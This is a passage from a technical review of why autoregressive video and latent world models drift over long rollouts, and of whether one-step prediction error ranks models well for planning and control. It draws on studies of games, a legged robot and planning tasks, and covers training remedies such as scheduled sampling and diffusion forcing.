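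Both models faced the same uncertainty and had the same four frames of history, so neither the uncertainty nor the limited history can explain the gap between them. Alonso and colleagues attribute it to DDPM training the network to predict the noise. When a frame is nearly all noise, the network can get a low loss by copying its input, but the sampler still has to recover a frame from that noise estimate. With the mixture x_τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε from the first section, an error in the noise estimate becomes (1 − τ)/τ times as large in the frame, or 99 times at τ = 0.01. EDM instead trains the network to predict the clean frame when noise dominates.

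If a model had to let colours drift in order to generate varied futures, removing the drift should make its videos more alike. *Clean Forcing* (2026) tests a correction that reduced saturation drift by 66% to 73% on one base model and by 80% to 85% on an adapted version. Dissimilarity between videos from different random seeds was 0.31 to 0.38 with the correction and 0.33 without it. A pixel-based measure of variety fell by 14% to 18%, but the base model's colour faults vary with the seed and may have inflated its score. The comparison covered only five clips.

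## The view that one-step training is sound and the drift comes from elsewhere

One-step training need not cause colour drift, even though the drift looks systematic. A model that predicts the full distribution of next frames accurately enough from real histories must also produce accurate rollouts, and the proof is short. Some researchers therefore look for the cause of drift in the network's hidden states, in rollouts that run past the trained length, or in the procedure that samples each frame.

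### How one-step errors add up to the error of a whole video

Let P be the distribution of real videos and Q the distribution of the model's rollouts. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of log(P/Q) over real videos. By the chain rule of probability, P and Q are both products of one-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns these products into sums:

log [P(y₁, …, y_T) / Q(y₁, …, y_T)] = Σ log [P(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / Q(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)]

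Here y₍<ₜ₎ stands for all the frames before frame t. Averaging both sides over real videos gives

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ E KL(P(· | y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ Q(· | y₍<ₜ₎))

The left side of the formula compares real videos with complete rollouts, while the right side conditions only on real histories, as in teacher forcing. The formula contains no error growth factor. *VeriCache* (2026) proves the same identity for language models.

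Training on log loss minimises the average of −log Q for the real next frame. This average equals the unpredictability of the world, which no model can reduce, plus the divergence in the formula, so lowering it on real histories brings the rollouts closer to real videos.

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a statement about what can go wrong:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q. For example, if real videos never turn yellow by frame 1,000, a TV of 0.22 means that at most 22% of rollouts do.

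| Divergence per frame, in nats | Total over 1,000 frames | Upper limit on TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.24 |

Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the last row gives no information. *VeriCache* also points out that if the average divergence per step never falls below some ε, the total over T steps is at least εT. A persistent flaw therefore makes rollouts easier to tell from real videos as they get longer, although the divergence grows linearly rather than exponentially.

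This is consistent with the earlier example of two models with the same squared error and very different drift. In that example y was always exactly 0, and both models predicted 0.01 with certainty. They gave the real outcome a probability of zero, so their log loss would have been infinite.

Now suppose that the world returns y to 0 at every step but adds random noise with standard deviation s, and that the models add the same noise to their predictions. The divergence per step is then

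(L²s² + 0.01²) / 2s² = L²/2 + 0.00005/s²

With L = 1.1 this is at least 0.6 nats, far too large for a useful guarantee. The noise moves recorded states slightly away from 0, so the data now show how the model responds there.

### Why a reported loss can hide the difference

The guarantee is useful at 0.0001 nats per frame but not at 0.01, and a developer might not notice the difference. Each latent frame in Huang and colleagues' system has 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. If a developer averages the loss over them, the gap shrinks from 0.0099 nats per frame to 0.0000024 nats per number. Rounding to four decimal places would hide a gap that small, and chance variation in the validation data could too. The loss also includes the world's unpredictability, which nobody knows for real video, so a developer can't tell from the loss how much the model could still improve.

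Plain squared error does not provide the guarantee at all. If the world and the model both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each latent number, the divergence per frame is

‖error in the mean‖² / 2s²

The same squared error can give a small or very large divergence, depending on s, the standard deviation of the noise in each number of the latent. To keep the divergence within 0.0001 nats, the error vector for the entire latent must be no longer than 1.4% of s. This is nearly impossible when the next frame is almost certain, because s is then close to 0. If the noise is not Gaussian, a model can predict the mean perfectly and still get the shape of the distribution wrong.

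Diffusion models need a different bound because they do not compute these probabilities directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give one, with extra terms for imperfect sampling and the memory bottleneck.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) notes that teacher forcing minimises KL(P ‖ Q), while people who judge generated samples in effect measure KL(Q ‖ P). The reverse divergence is also a sum of per-step terms, but its histories come from the model, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves for language models. If a model produces an impossible video 1% of the time and is otherwise perfect, the forward divergence is only 0.01 nats for the whole video, but the reverse divergence is infinite. The low forward value still limits how often such failures occur.

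### When imitation has no penalty for length

The chain rule does not show how much data a model needs to reach a low divergence. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answer this for imitation learning. Their program chooses, from a set of candidates Π, the one that gives the highest probability to n recordings of an expert. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

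extra cost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total cost of the task and |Π| is the number of candidates. The number of steps, T, does not appear. The older analysis, which leads to the T²e bound, has an additional factor of T.

The proof relies on the probability that the program and the expert disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert can therefore show how likely such a disagreement is in the program's own runs.

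The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert has to be one of the candidates.
- The total cost must have a fixed limit. If every step can cost up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows with length.
- The program has to use the same parameters at every step. Otherwise log |Π| usually grows with T.

Experts who choose at random are harder to imitate. When the loss at each step can be as high as 1, the number of recordings needed can grow with T², even for methods such as DAgger.

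Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators with the same network design as their experts. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with task length. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the gap did grow, as did a measure of how complex the expert's network had to be. In video, the expert is the real world, which no practical network can reproduce exactly.

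They also describe a two-step task where consulting the expert helps for another reason. The expert's first choice is too complicated to learn from a modest number of recordings, but a mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A program that trains on its own states can ignore the difficult choice and learn the correction. Repairing a flawed frame might likewise be easier for a video model than avoiding every flaw.

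### Models that cannot match the world exactly

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where no candidate matches the expert. They measure error by squared Hellinger distance, another way to quantify how much two distributions differ. Even if the best candidate is within ε² of the expert over the whole sequence, log-loss training can select one whose error is proportional to ε²T.

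Suppose that one real video in 1,000 is unusual. Model A is perfect on the other 999 but has an excess log loss of 2 nats per frame on the unusual one, which averages to 0.002 nats per frame over all videos. Model B has an excess loss of 0.0015 nats per frame on every video, so its average loss is lower and training selects it. Over 1,000 frames, however, the total variation distance between A's rollouts and real videos is at most 0.001. For B, the distance is about 0.61 if its error is a small constant offset under Gaussian noise.

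Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error of any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses can grow in proportion to T. Their proof uses separate parameters for each step and an exponentially small mismatch, so the result may have little relevance to practical networks. An estimator that compares candidates on whole sequences avoids this growth but requires an impractical amount of computation.

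Continuous outputs create another problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a program can learn a smooth function from n exact examples with an error of about 1/n, yet still be expected to get the exact value wrong every time. The older guarantees are based on exact matches, so they are useless here, and the log-loss guarantee needs similarly strict accuracy.

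Their main theorem concerns systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. Even in these systems, a smooth, deterministic program's error in use can be 1.05^T times its error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings, each with an expert whose behaviour would destabilise the other system. Whatever the program learns from the recordings, it destabilises one of the two systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the experts poorly.

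This theorem does not carry over directly to video, because its proof requires a program with no information about how its actions change the state. A video model's "action" is the next frame, which the system appends to the history, so its effect is known. But most video models predict continuous numbers, so the difficulty of exact matching remains. Models that predict tokens are closer to the setting where the log-loss guarantee holds.

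Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the exponential error growth they describe. In simulation, a diffusion model that produced the actions accumulated less error than a network trained on squared error, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. Sufficiently varied expert data also prevents the exponential growth, much as noise revealed the growth factor in the example above. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the last two remedies for robot control.

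### Hidden states that lose their variety

Some researchers look inside the network for the cause of drift. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization*, measured the effective rank of its hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

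Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18.

They trained a diffusion-forcing model on 18,000 Minecraft recordings. In a rollout from a late checkpoint, the effective rank dropped sharply at about the frame where the picture collapsed. PSNR and LPIPS did not consistently identify that frame. During training, effective rank peaked after about 10% of the data and then declined. They attribute the decline to the network learning to copy neighbouring frames.

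The timing shows only a correlation. An overexposed or noisy frame might produce hidden states with little variety, so the drop in effective rank could be a result of the collapse. Effective rank also doesn't closely match image quality across checkpoints. At 8,000 training steps, the effective rank was still relatively high, but the image-quality score was at its lowest.

Their remedy adds a term to the loss that spreads the hidden states out. One version, SIGReg, pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions, and another pushes them towards a uniform distribution. Each test started from 100 real frames and generated 1,100 more. After 16,000 training steps, the VBench scores were:

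| Training | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion forcing alone | 38.65 | 44.37 |
| + SIGReg | 55.56 | 69.51 |
| + uniformity term | 53.78 | 72.08 |
| + term that rewards effective rank directly | 37.05 | 37.49 |

Because the training data and histories stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that the two successful terms reduced the collapse. It does not show that low effective rank caused the collapse. If it had, rewarding effective rank directly should have helped, unless that term failed to raise the rank during rollouts. The scores also measure only how the frames look, not whether the game still responded correctly to the player.

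### Rollouts longer than the training clips

By the chain rule, the divergence over a whole rollout is the sum of the divergences at each frame. Training on five-second clips provides no direct evidence about frames two minutes in, so a low loss on those clips doesn't guarantee low divergence over a long video.

The 2026 essay *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models* argues that short training context is a central cause of drift. Self Forcing trains on its own rollouts for only about five seconds, and its larger teacher model has a similar context length. Beyond that point the model is extrapolating, and the errors after 30 seconds may be unlike those after five. As support, the essay cites large commercial models, which extend videos much more reliably, and observes that common subjects such as a city walk drift less. These are impressions from experience, and commercial models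 differ in size, data and training as well as context length.

Part of the drift may come from how a transformer represents time. It commonly rotates its internal vectors by angles that depend on the frame's position, and some angles change quickly while others change slowly. *Train Short, Inference Long* (2026) measures how many turns each rotation completes within a training clip of 21 latent frames. The slow rotations complete only part of a turn, so later frames use angles that did not occur in training. *Helios* calls such unfamiliar positions a major source of drift and avoids them by numbering frames relative to the current window.

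*In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a causal effect. A transformer stores numbers for each past chunk of video so that it does not have to process the chunk again. It computes these numbers using the ones stored for earlier chunks, so the same frames can produce different numbers depending on which earlier chunks the network used.

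One experiment compared three ways of generating a new chunk from the same six past chunks, changing only how the network stored the last of the six. When the network processed that chunk alone, as it does with the first chunk in training, the next chunk showed no drift. When it processed the chunk together with a combination of earlier entries that never occurred in training, the next chunk degraded. Keeping the first chunk in that combination did not help. The frames and the network's weights were identical in all three cases, so the way the network stored the chunk caused the difference in this example.

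Their full method keeps the stored entries close to those seen in training, without retraining the model. On two-minute videos from Self Forcing, the colour stability score rose from 25.5 to 72.4 and the motion stability score from 46.9 to 89.1. For LongLive, which had trained on minute-long videos, colour stability rose only from 60.0 to 70.9, as one would expect if training length matters. These gains don't measure the effect of unfamiliar entries alone, because the method also changes which chunks the model reads, and storing chunks separately may stop old errors from passing into new entries. Both models generate video from text, without actions.

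*Rolling Sink* (2026) similarly reports slower drift over five minutes when the stored entries behave much as they did within the training length. A competing method that only adjusts positions still drifted, so unfamiliar positions don't explain all of the drift. A longer context is not always involved either, since Chen, Zhang and Wang's Minecraft model collapsed with a fixed window of 20 frames.

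### Too few sampling steps

Even a well-trained network can produce poor frames if the sampler takes too few steps to remove the noise. The sampler then draws from a different distribution than it would with many steps, and the training loss does not include this error.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect on the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. Their model received four real frames and generated 46 more, one at a time, each from the latest four. LPIPS rose gradually over the rollout as weapons and textures lost accuracy. With more denoising steps per frame, LPIPS was lower throughout but still rose.

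Only the number of sampling steps changed, so that number affects rollout quality. It is less clear whether it affects compounding, because LPIPS would also be lower at every horizon if more steps improved each frame by a similar amount without changing how errors grow. DIAMOND's comparison of DDPM and EDM also showed that more sampling steps cannot make up for every fault in the network.

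## Does a lower one-step error pick the better world model?

Comparing one-step errors is the easiest way to choose between several trained models. This works if the model with the lowest one-step error also gives the best rollouts. Researchers have tested whether it does on a video game, on planning from images and on a walking robot, and the answer depends on how the models differ.

### GameNGen's one-step score

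*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, an early video world model that simulates DOOM. The researchers trained a program to play the game, recorded its play from its first random moves onwards, and retrained an image generator to predict each frame from the previous 64 frames and key presses. Given real frames as history, the model predicted the next frame with an average PSNR of 29.43 decibels across 2,048 held-out recordings. That is a typical pixel error of about 3.4% of the range from black to white, comparable to a heavily compressed JPEG.

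In rollouts, the same model often left the recorded path after a few steps, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up, so PSNR against the recording fell steadily. People still found the output hard to tell from the real game. Ten raters saw short clips of both side by side and picked out the real one 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right in 50% of 150 comparisons. The developers, who knew the simulation's weaknesses, could often tell within seconds, and a three-second clip can't show whether the game stays consistent with what happened a minute earlier. But the ratings suggest that the falling PSNR overstated how much the picture had deteriorated.

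Valevski and colleagues also compared models trained on different data. One learned from the recordings of the game-playing program and the other from recordings of random key presses. They tested both on 2,048 recordings of people playing:

| Training data | PSNR of the first frame, after real history | PSNR after three seconds of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Program's play | 25.06 | 19.02 |
| Random key presses | 24.42 | 16.84 |

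The same model did better on both one-step prediction and the rollout, but the one-step gap was small enough to make the choice look unimportant. The one-step gap of 0.64 decibels corresponds to a squared error about 16% higher for the worse model, and the rollout gap of 2.18 decibels corresponds to one about 65% higher.

Compounding error may not account for all of that widening. In a smaller set of examples, the gap after three seconds was 0.74 decibels near the start of a level, 3.71 at a medium distance and 2.12 far away. Random key presses seldom take a player far, so recordings made that way may lack the places at a medium distance. A model can copy most of an unfamiliar room from the real history on the first frame, but three seconds later it has to draw views that the history did not contain.

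GameNGen trains with history corruption, in this case random noise added to past frames. Valevski and colleagues also trained a version without the noise and rolled out both versions for 64 frames on 512 recordings. Quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames only in the version trained without noise. A developer who scored only the next frame would have missed most of that difference.

### Near and far goals in TwoRoom

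GameNGen offers only a few comparisons of this kind, and its developers did not set out to test the one-step score. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) examines the question more directly using LeWorldModel, a small latent world model that plans from images. In the TwoRoom task, a dot must reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The planner samples 300 action sequences, rolls the model forward for each, and keeps the 30 whose predicted endpoints are closest to the latent of a goal image. It then samples new sequences near those 30 and repeats.

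Singh compared the checkpoint that LeWorldModel's developers released with two checkpoints from a reimplementation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The one-step errors below are relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves, so a value under 1 beats that baseline. Near goals come from 25 frames later in a recorded episode and far goals from 100 frames later. Each percentage is the share of 50 episodes in which the dot reached the goal:

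| Checkpoint | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success on near goals rises as one-step error falls. But the checkpoint that reached the most far goals, by a wide margin, had seven times the lowest one-step error. It came from a faulty training run in which the model received only one of every five actions.

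The statistical evidence is stronger for the reversal on far goals than for the order on near goals. With 50 steps allowed, the earlier version reached 23 far goals that the released version missed, while the released version reached only two that the earlier version missed. On near goals, the corrected version's lead over each of the others could be chance, with p-values of about 0.06. All of these figures come from a single training seed, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the same training were repeated.

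The two more accurate checkpoints failed by overshooting. Given 50 steps to reach far goals, they finished 117 and 123 units away on average, compared with 111 for random actions and 41 for the earlier version. Compounding error over longer rollouts does not obviously explain this, because each plan covers 25 frames however far the goal is. Singh suggests that a sharper model may push the planner towards extreme actions, but did not test this. The earlier version also read one past frame where the others read three, and its training differed in other ways, so one-step accuracy may not have caused the reversal.

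The far goals are an unusual test, too. A goal 100 frames ahead requires an episode that ran to the 101-frame maximum, usually because the data-collection program ran out of time. The program solved only 1.5% of those episodes. LeWorldModel's paper specifies far goals and 150 steps, but its released code uses near goals and 50 steps, and only the code's settings reproduce the published success rate of about 87%.

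Singh also found that a one-step score can be measured incorrectly. The corrected model's validation loss was 4.60 in the usual evaluation mode, but about 0.015 on the same clips in training mode. The cause was a layer that rescales the network's internal values using stored averages, which had lagged behind the changing weights. Recomputing the averages without changing any weights reduced the validation loss to 0.0086. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could have chosen it only because its averages happened to be up to date.

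### Better predictions without better plans

Other researchers have studied LeWorldModel with more training runs. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training the released checkpoints with three seeds and measured both one-step error and planning after every epoch, or pass through the training data. To get errors in physical units, they trained a separate decoder to read positions and angles from the latents. On PushT, the block-pushing task, the results were:

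| Further epochs | One-step error, in thousandths | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 2.27 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 93.6% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 2.03 | 94.7% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 94.7% |

The first epoch improved both one-step error and success. Over the 15 checkpoints from epochs one to five, the correlation between the two was −0.010. The task was still hard enough to show further gains. When the block started in a part of the workspace that was rare in the training data, success was 80% at first, 89% after one epoch and 88% after five.

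The later gains in accuracy may still have helped planning, despite the near-zero correlation. One-step error varied by only about 15% among those checkpoints, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation cannot detect a change in success smaller than four to seven percentage points. On a cube-moving task, an unmodified model reached between 58% and 84% of its goals depending only on the planner's random seed. TwoRoom provides a stronger test because further training cut one-step error there by 93%. Success changed by −0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1.

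A planner can choose well despite much of a model's error because it only has to compare plans. Suppose three plans would end at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the goal. If a model predicts 6, 7 and 8, it is wrong by 5 every time, but the planner still picks the first plan, which is the best. A model that predicts 1.8, 1.6 and 3 is wrong by at most 0.8, but the planner picks the second plan because its predicted distance is the smallest.

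Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, split prediction error along these lines. Let rₖ be the error in the predicted endpoint of plan k, r̄ the average error over all K plans, and δₖ the remainder, so that rₖ = r̄ + δₖ. The mean squared error is then

(1/K) Σ ‖rₖ‖² = ‖r̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖δₖ‖²

The shared part r̄ shifts all the predicted endpoints together and usually has little effect on their order, but squared error counts it in full.

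To test whether this matters in practice, Lu and colleagues took 128 plans from the planner at each starting point and ran each one in the simulator, so every model chose from the same plans with known outcomes. They continued training two families of models on five tasks, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. The error in the predicted endpoint fell in all 18, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only seven. In one combination on the cube task, the error fell by 23% but the chosen plans were no better.

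They measured the error after 25 steps, so replacing a one-step score with a rollout score would not by itself solve this problem. A better guide was the part of the error in predicted costs that can change the order of plans. Reducing that part had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the total prediction error. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put all items in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

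Training can also change the scale on which errors in learned latents are measured. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. LeWorldModel has a loss term that keeps the latents of different images apart. Without it, the latents collapsed, which made the next one very easy to predict. Prediction error after five steps fell by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success fell on every task.

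### Rollout error on a walking robot

Planning success depends on the planner and the goals as well as on the model's rollouts. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, also by Singh, compares one-step error with rollout error directly. No other group has reproduced the audit. The model predicts 45 body measurements of a four-legged robot, such as its velocity and joint angles, 50 times a second. It receives no images, so the results may not carry over to video, but models this small take so little compute that researchers can train dozens of them.

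The comparison of teacher forcing with rollout training from the first section looks like this at more horizons, again on episodes that the models had not seen:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time ahead, in seconds | 0.02 | 0.48 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Teacher forcing's error divided by rollout training's | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The ratio at 368 steps is lower than the 5.9 given earlier because it uses a different measure of error. A one-step check would favour teacher forcing by 10%, but a check at two seconds would favour rollout training by a factor of two. By then, the teacher-forced model's joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees on average, compared with 3.4 for rollout training. Its predicted position for the robot was off by 0.84 metres, compared with 0.51 for rollout training, while the robot travelled 1.5 metres. Both position errors were larger than the 0.45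 metres obtained by assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity.

Singh then measured how strongly each model enlarges its own errors. The method starts two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, gives them the same joint commands, and tracks the distance between them. The growth rate is the λ of the earlier formula exp(λt), applied to the model instead of the world, so it is positive when small errors grow and negative when they die out. It fell as models trained on longer rollouts:

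| Steps predicted in each training example | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

At 50 steps a second, these rates multiply the error by an average of 1.012 per step for models trained one step ahead and 0.973 for those trained on 32 steps. The difference is barely noticeable over a single step, but over two seconds, or 100 steps, a small error grows to 3.4 times its original size in the one-step models and shrinks to 6% of it in the 32-step models.

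This is the closest thing to a measured version of the two-model example, but the growth rate alone is not a reliable score. The robot's developers released a version of the model that predicted accurately despite a growth rate of +0.70. They trained it on about 750 times as much data, which may have included the test episodes. A negative rate does not guarantee accuracy either, because a model can damp old errors and still add large new ones at every step. Of 17 models that did worse at 100 steps than assuming the robot stayed in its last state, 15 had a rate of zero or below.

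### When the ranking holds and when it reverses

Singh also ranked whole collections of models by their error at one step, eight steps and 100 steps. The table gives the rank correlation of each shorter check with the 100-step error:

| Models compared | Number | One-step error | Eight-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | 57 | −0.50 | – |
| Compressed copies | 40 | +0.89 | – |
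| Both of the above together | 97 | +0.32 | +0.84 |
| Larger collection, mostly compressed copies | 255 | +0.78 | +0.95 |
| Multilayer perceptrons | 13 | −0.69 | +0.76 |
| Transformers | 13 | −0.61 | +0.73 |
| Recurrent state-space models | 12 | +0.88 | +0.86 |

Among separately trained models, a lower one-step error tended to go with a higher error at 100 steps (correlation −0.50). Much of this comes from nine of the 57 models, which had trained only one step ahead and had the lowest one-step errors and the highest long-run errors. A collection without such models could give a different correlation, so −0.50 is not a general estimate of how one-step error relates to long-run error.

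The correlation of +0.88 for recurrent state-space models, which carry a partly random hidden state from step to step, appears to support the one-step check, but it may describe only how failing models compare with one another. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), an earlier paper on the same robot, reports that a model of this type collapsed when it ran on its own output, possibly because of a mistake in the reimplementation.

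The result for compressed copies is more useful. Singh made them from trained models by rounding the weights to fewer digits or removing some weights or units. One-step error ranked the copies in nearly the right order but greatly understated the damage. A model with 30% of its weights removed kept 90% of its advantage over the last-state rule at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps, and at 368 steps it did worse than the rule. Compression at this level did not detectably change the growth rate, which may be why the order held even though the damage grew.

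Compressing a world model can lower its prediction error and still make its choice of actions worse. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) examines latent world models whose weights are stored at low precision. It compared 200 sets of candidate actions and found 19 in which the choice of action had become worse. In 16 of those 19, prediction error had gone down.

The most accurate robot models were also not the most useful for training. Singh fine-tuned the released model on data from another physics simulator and saved 18 copies at different stages. All 18 predicted that simulator better than the released model did, at both one step and eight steps. Singh then trained walking programs inside each copy, and 13 of the 18 copies produced programs that mostly failed to walk. Those 13 included the three copies with the lowest one-step error and the three with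 the lowest eight-step error.

These errors were measured on recorded motions, but a program learning to walk tries motions not in any recording. In earlier models from the same audit, the failing programs went about seven times as far from the training data as the developers' own walking program. Running that trusted program inside each fine-tuned copy ranked the copies better, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with walking quality. However, this test may only measure how far fine-tuning had moved a copy from the original, and a team building its first model would have no trusted program to run.

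### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave a name to the gap between how developers train a model and what they want from it. When an agent plans with a learned model, training maximises the probability that the model gives to the next recorded state, while the planner maximises reward. Improving the first does not necessarily improve the second.

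Researchers tested whether better one-step predictions lead to more reward, using 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running two-legged robot. The models predicted physical states instead of images. On recordings of expert behaviour, models that gave higher probability to the next state tended to earn their agents more reward. When the test data covered the whole range of possible states, there was no clear trend. The results differed because an agent that performs the task well never encounters much of that range.

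In another experiment, they searched for a model that scores well on one-step prediction but performs badly. They started from a cart model with a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible, with a large penalty if the one-step score dropped. The reward fell to 98, while the one-step score improved slightly. This shows that such models exist very close to good ones, but not how often ordinary training produces them, since the search was designed to produce failures.

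Objective mismatch is broader than compounding error. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats compounding error as one main form of the mismatch. The shared error that Lu and colleagues identified is another example, and it would remain even if errors never grew. The survey also reports a counterargument from Bayesian theory, that one-step transitions contain all the information an agent needs to learn a model and choose actions. This agrees with the chain-rule argument for one-step training, but it describes what an ideal learner could do with the data. It doesn't show that one-step scores rank imperfect models correctly.

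### When a one-step check is informative

One-step error is most useful for comparing models that respond similarly to their own mistakes. Their rollouts differ mainly in the size of the new mistakes at each step, which is what one-step error measures. Compressed copies of the same model come close to meeting this condition, but models that differ in training method, amount of noise in the history or number of past frames often do not.

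The robot models allow a rough estimate of how much lower the one-step error must be to offset faster error growth. Models trained one step ahead had a one-step error 14% lower than those trained on eight of their own steps. With growth rates of +0.61 and −0.43 per second, respectively, the error recursion multiplies a constant one-step error over 100 steps (two seconds) by at most 194 for the models trained one step ahead and 67 for those trained on eight steps. The models trained one step ahead would therefore need a one-step error about 65% lower than the others' to have the same worst-case error after two seconds. In the rollouts, their error after two seconds was 2.6 times that of the models trained on eight steps.

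A very large difference in one-step error can still reveal a fault. Singh's first TwoRoom models received only one action in five and had a held-out loss of 0.306. Fixing this and three other faults in the data pipeline reduced the loss to 0.0086. A model that predicts barely better than assuming nothing moves has probably not learned the effects of actions, although it may still win some comparisons, as the far goals in TwoRoom show.

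Small differences in one-step error are much less informative, even between models with the same training method. The 40 networks that Samanta and Behera trained on fluid flow had almost identical one-step errors, and those errors did not predict which networks would drift. A developer can estimate how much of a difference is due to chance by training the same model from several random seeds.

Short rollouts are a natural replacement for one-step error. For the robot, eight-step rollouts ranked models much better than single steps did, but video probably needs longer ones. At GameNGen's 20 frames per second, eight frames last only 0.4 seconds. The version without history corruption broke down only after 10 to 20 frames, and some of the text-to-video models discussed earlier kept their colours for 15 or even 35 seconds before they drifted, so an eight-frame rollout would have missed both kinds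 of failure.

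## Does training on generated or corrupted frames close the gap?

If exposure bias is the main cause of drift, changing the histories that a model is conditioned on during training should remove the drift. Researchers have tried this since 2015, first with text and then with video.

### Scheduled sampling and the missing target

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) introduced an early and influential method in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each step of a training sequence, the model reads the real previous word with probability ε and otherwise reads a word it has just generated. ε starts near 1 and gradually falls during training. The target is always the real next word.

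Ferenc Huszár argued in *How (not) to Train Your Generative Model* (2015) that training a model to predict recorded frames from its own generated ones can lead even a perfect learner to the wrong answer. Suppose every video has two frames. The first shows a light that is red or green with equal probability, and the second shows the light unchanged. If the model generates the first frame itself, its colour matches the recording only half the time, so half of the generated red lights are followed by a recorded green one. When half of the histories are generated, the model learns that red follows red 75% of the time, although the true figure is 100%. When all of them are generated, it learns a figure of 50%, which means that its prediction ignores the first frame.

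Early work on games largely avoided this problem because Atari games are nearly deterministic. A model that replays the recorded actions should stay close to the recording, so the recorded next frame is still a reasonable target. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, trained a model first on one-step predictions, then on rollouts of three and five steps. Chiappa, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, found that feeding a model more of its own predictions during training made it more accurate over long rollouts but less accurate over short ones. Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains a model to predict the recorded next state from a state it has generated, which teaches it to return to the recorded path.

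### Adding noise to real frames

History corruption avoids Huszár's problem because the damaged frames still come from the recording. GameNGen adds noise to past frames in this way. Diffusion forcing, which Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats every frame of a clip as both history and target:

1. Draw a separate noise level for each frame of a recorded clip.
2. Mix each frame with that amount of noise.
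3. Train the network to restore every frame, using the noisy frames before it as history.

Some past frames are almost clean and others almost pure noise, so the model cannot rely fully on any one of them.

Hu and colleagues compared diffusion forcing with teacher forcing while developing MIRA, using a smaller model that generates one player's view. After four seconds, the length of the training clips, Fréchet Video Distance was 163 with diffusion forcing and 944 with teacher forcing. They then ran both models for five minutes and tracked Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a similar measure for single frames. FID stayed low and flat with diffusion forcing, but with teacher forcing it rose sharply after the first four seconds and stayed about ten times as high.

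The noise may not explain all of this difference. The teacher-forced model was trained to predict one frame per clip, while the diffusion-forcing model was trained on all 40 latents in the clip at once. Both models trained on the same number of clips, so the diffusion-forcing model trained on far more predictions.

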